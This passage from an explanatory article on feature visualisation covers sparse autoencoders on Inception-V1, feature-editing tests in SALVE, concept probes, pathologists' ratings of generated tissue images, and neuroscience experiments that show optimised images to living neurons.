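D is a table of weights that the autoencoder learns, and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_k|. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second keeps most of the numbers in z at or near zero, so that a few features describe each image. Activation maximisation can then search for an image that makes one feature, z_k, large, as it would for a unit.

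In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the early layers of Inception-V1, training the autoencoders on up to 5 billion activations sampled at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. They revealed additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known ones, although *Curve Detectors* had described the original family as covering every orientation. Gorton also tested the detectors on artificial curves, so the finding does not depend on interpreting the pictures. The method also split some mixed units into more specific features.

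Cammarata's team is less impressed with sparse autoencoders. According to 高, the team's measurements show that the autoencoders' features respond several times more broadly than the original units. This does not rule out Gorton's result, because a detector for a missing angle can be real even if the average feature is too broad.

*SALVE* tests features by editing the network. Its main example is a ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten kinds of object. Activation maximisation of one feature began with noise, went through circular shapes and ended with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. To weaken a feature's effect on class i, the method changes the weights of the last layer:

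w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

Here w_ij is the weight from activation j to class i, c_j is the feature's contribution to activation j, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 2, a weight falls to zero if |c_j| is 0.5 and keeps 80% of its value if |c_j| is 0.1.

Weakening the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other classes. On a picture containing both a church and a golf ball, weakening the feature changed the answer from "church" to "golf ball". Weakening a "tower" feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely affected churches, probably because some old pumps are shaped like columns, whereas churches have other recognisable parts such as stained glass.

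The edits show that these features affect the decision, which is consistent with both the softmax argument and the density reading. They are weaker evidence that the feature visualisations are accurate, because the researcher picked each class's main feature by how strongly photographs of that class activate it. Weakening that feature would have hurt recognition of the class whatever the visualisation looked like.

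Analysts can also choose a concept first and look for a matching direction among the activations. For example, they collect photographs with and without horses and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights give the "horse" direction. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how easily this method can find something other than the concept. They took photographs without horses that the first classifier had mistaken for horses, and trained a second classifier to detect those. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way, without any examples of their concept, were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing.

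The two directions for the same concept were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for sink and toilet. Much of a "horse" direction may therefore represent fields, fences or other things that often appear with horses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend looking at feature visualisations of such directions because analysts who name a direction in advance are prone to see what they expect. They acknowledge the doubts that Zimmermann and Geirhos have raised about such images, but an image can be useful without being a complete explanation. If the image for "horse" shows mostly fence, the analyst has good reason to check the direction on photographs of fences.

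Optimised images can also show combinations that no photograph contains, so these images can't be checked against photographs. For example, Jensen added DINOv3's directions for corn kernels and a triumphal arch, and optimising an image for the sum produced a "kernel arch".

### Tissue types in pathology

In pathology, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* compares class images with expert judgement. The researchers left UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue, unchanged and trained one linear layer on top to recognise nine kinds of tissue from bowel cancer slides. They then generated images by maximising each class logit for 8,192 steps. Four pathologists labelled both real scans and generated images.

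The researchers measured the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.75 for the scans and 0.31 for the class images. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, two of them would agree on about 78% of the scans and 39% of the class images on average. They still recognised several tissues fairly consistently in the class images, including fat, with its large empty-looking cells, and dense groups of lymphocytes. They often disagreed about smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumours, which look similar under the microscope. Agreement was even lower for images of 11 types of cancer.

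The study also includes images made by a different method, which averages the activations of similar real tissue samples at a middle layer, then searches for an image that reproduces the average. For the nine tissues, these images had a kappa of 0.58. The comparison isn't exact, because these images come from another layer and have no single correct label. But the result fits those for VITAL, where matching real activations also gave more recognisable pictures than maximising a score.

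The density reading matters here because the visualised units are class logits. A pathologist who recognises fat in an image confirms that it resembles fat, but not that the classifier relies on the features shown. A good learned density of fat images would produce the same resemblance. The researchers trained the last layer with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, so the class weights may share a component that affects the images but not the decisions.

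The researchers measured agreement between experts but did not test whether the images explain decisions. They describe the images as "exploratory summaries of learned patterns rather than causal explanations". They made the images from only one training run for each task, and warn that the results depend on the choice of layer and the search settings. The images could still suggest unfamiliar tissue features for pathologists to look for on real slides.

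### Showing the image to the cell

Neuroscientists can't compute a gradient through a living brain, so in 2019 Carlos Ponce and his colleagues used an evolutionary search. They showed monkeys synthetic images while recording from cells in a late visual area of the brain. To turn lists of numbers into images, they used a generator trained on photographs, of the kind Nguyen and his co-authors had used on artificial networks. A program kept and recombined the lists that had produced the strongest responses. After many rounds, the images often activated a cell more strongly than any of the photographs tested.

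Two other groups that year instead trained artificial networks to predict how the cells they recorded respond to images. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo worked with monkeys, and Edgar Walker and his colleagues worked with mice. Both groups used activation maximisation on the networks, then showed the resulting images to the real cells. The synthetic images generally drove the cells more strongly than the comparison images.

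This last step closes a gap that looking at the image leaves open. Let f be the response of the cell and f̂ the prediction of the network. Activation maximisation finds

x* = arg max f̂(x)

which only guarantees that f̂(x*) is high. The image may exploit some quirk of the network, as noise images do with classifiers, and it could look convincing all the same. Showing x* to the cell measures f(x*) directly. If the cell responds strongly, the image has captured something about the cell and not just about the model of it.

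An artificial network has no such gap, since f̂ and f are the same function and the search measures the activation at every step. The viewer's description of the image is still uncertain. If someone says that unit 55 detects V shapes, a test of the claim is to make new images from that description and run them through the network. Neuroscientists need this test too, because a strong response to an image does not show which part of it matters.

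Binxu Wang and Ponce continued this work in a 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* study that relates the responses of cells at several stages of the visual system to images of objects and textures. Researchers usually choose the test pictures themselves, so they can miss the patterns a cell responds to most strongly, according to Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026). Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be useful but "can also be a trap". In the new study, the cells' responses guide an image generator.

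The softmax argument does not apply to these experiments, because a nerve cell's firing rate is not a class logit. The image prior still matters, because the cell is shown only images that the generator can produce, and it might respond even more strongly to an image outside that set.
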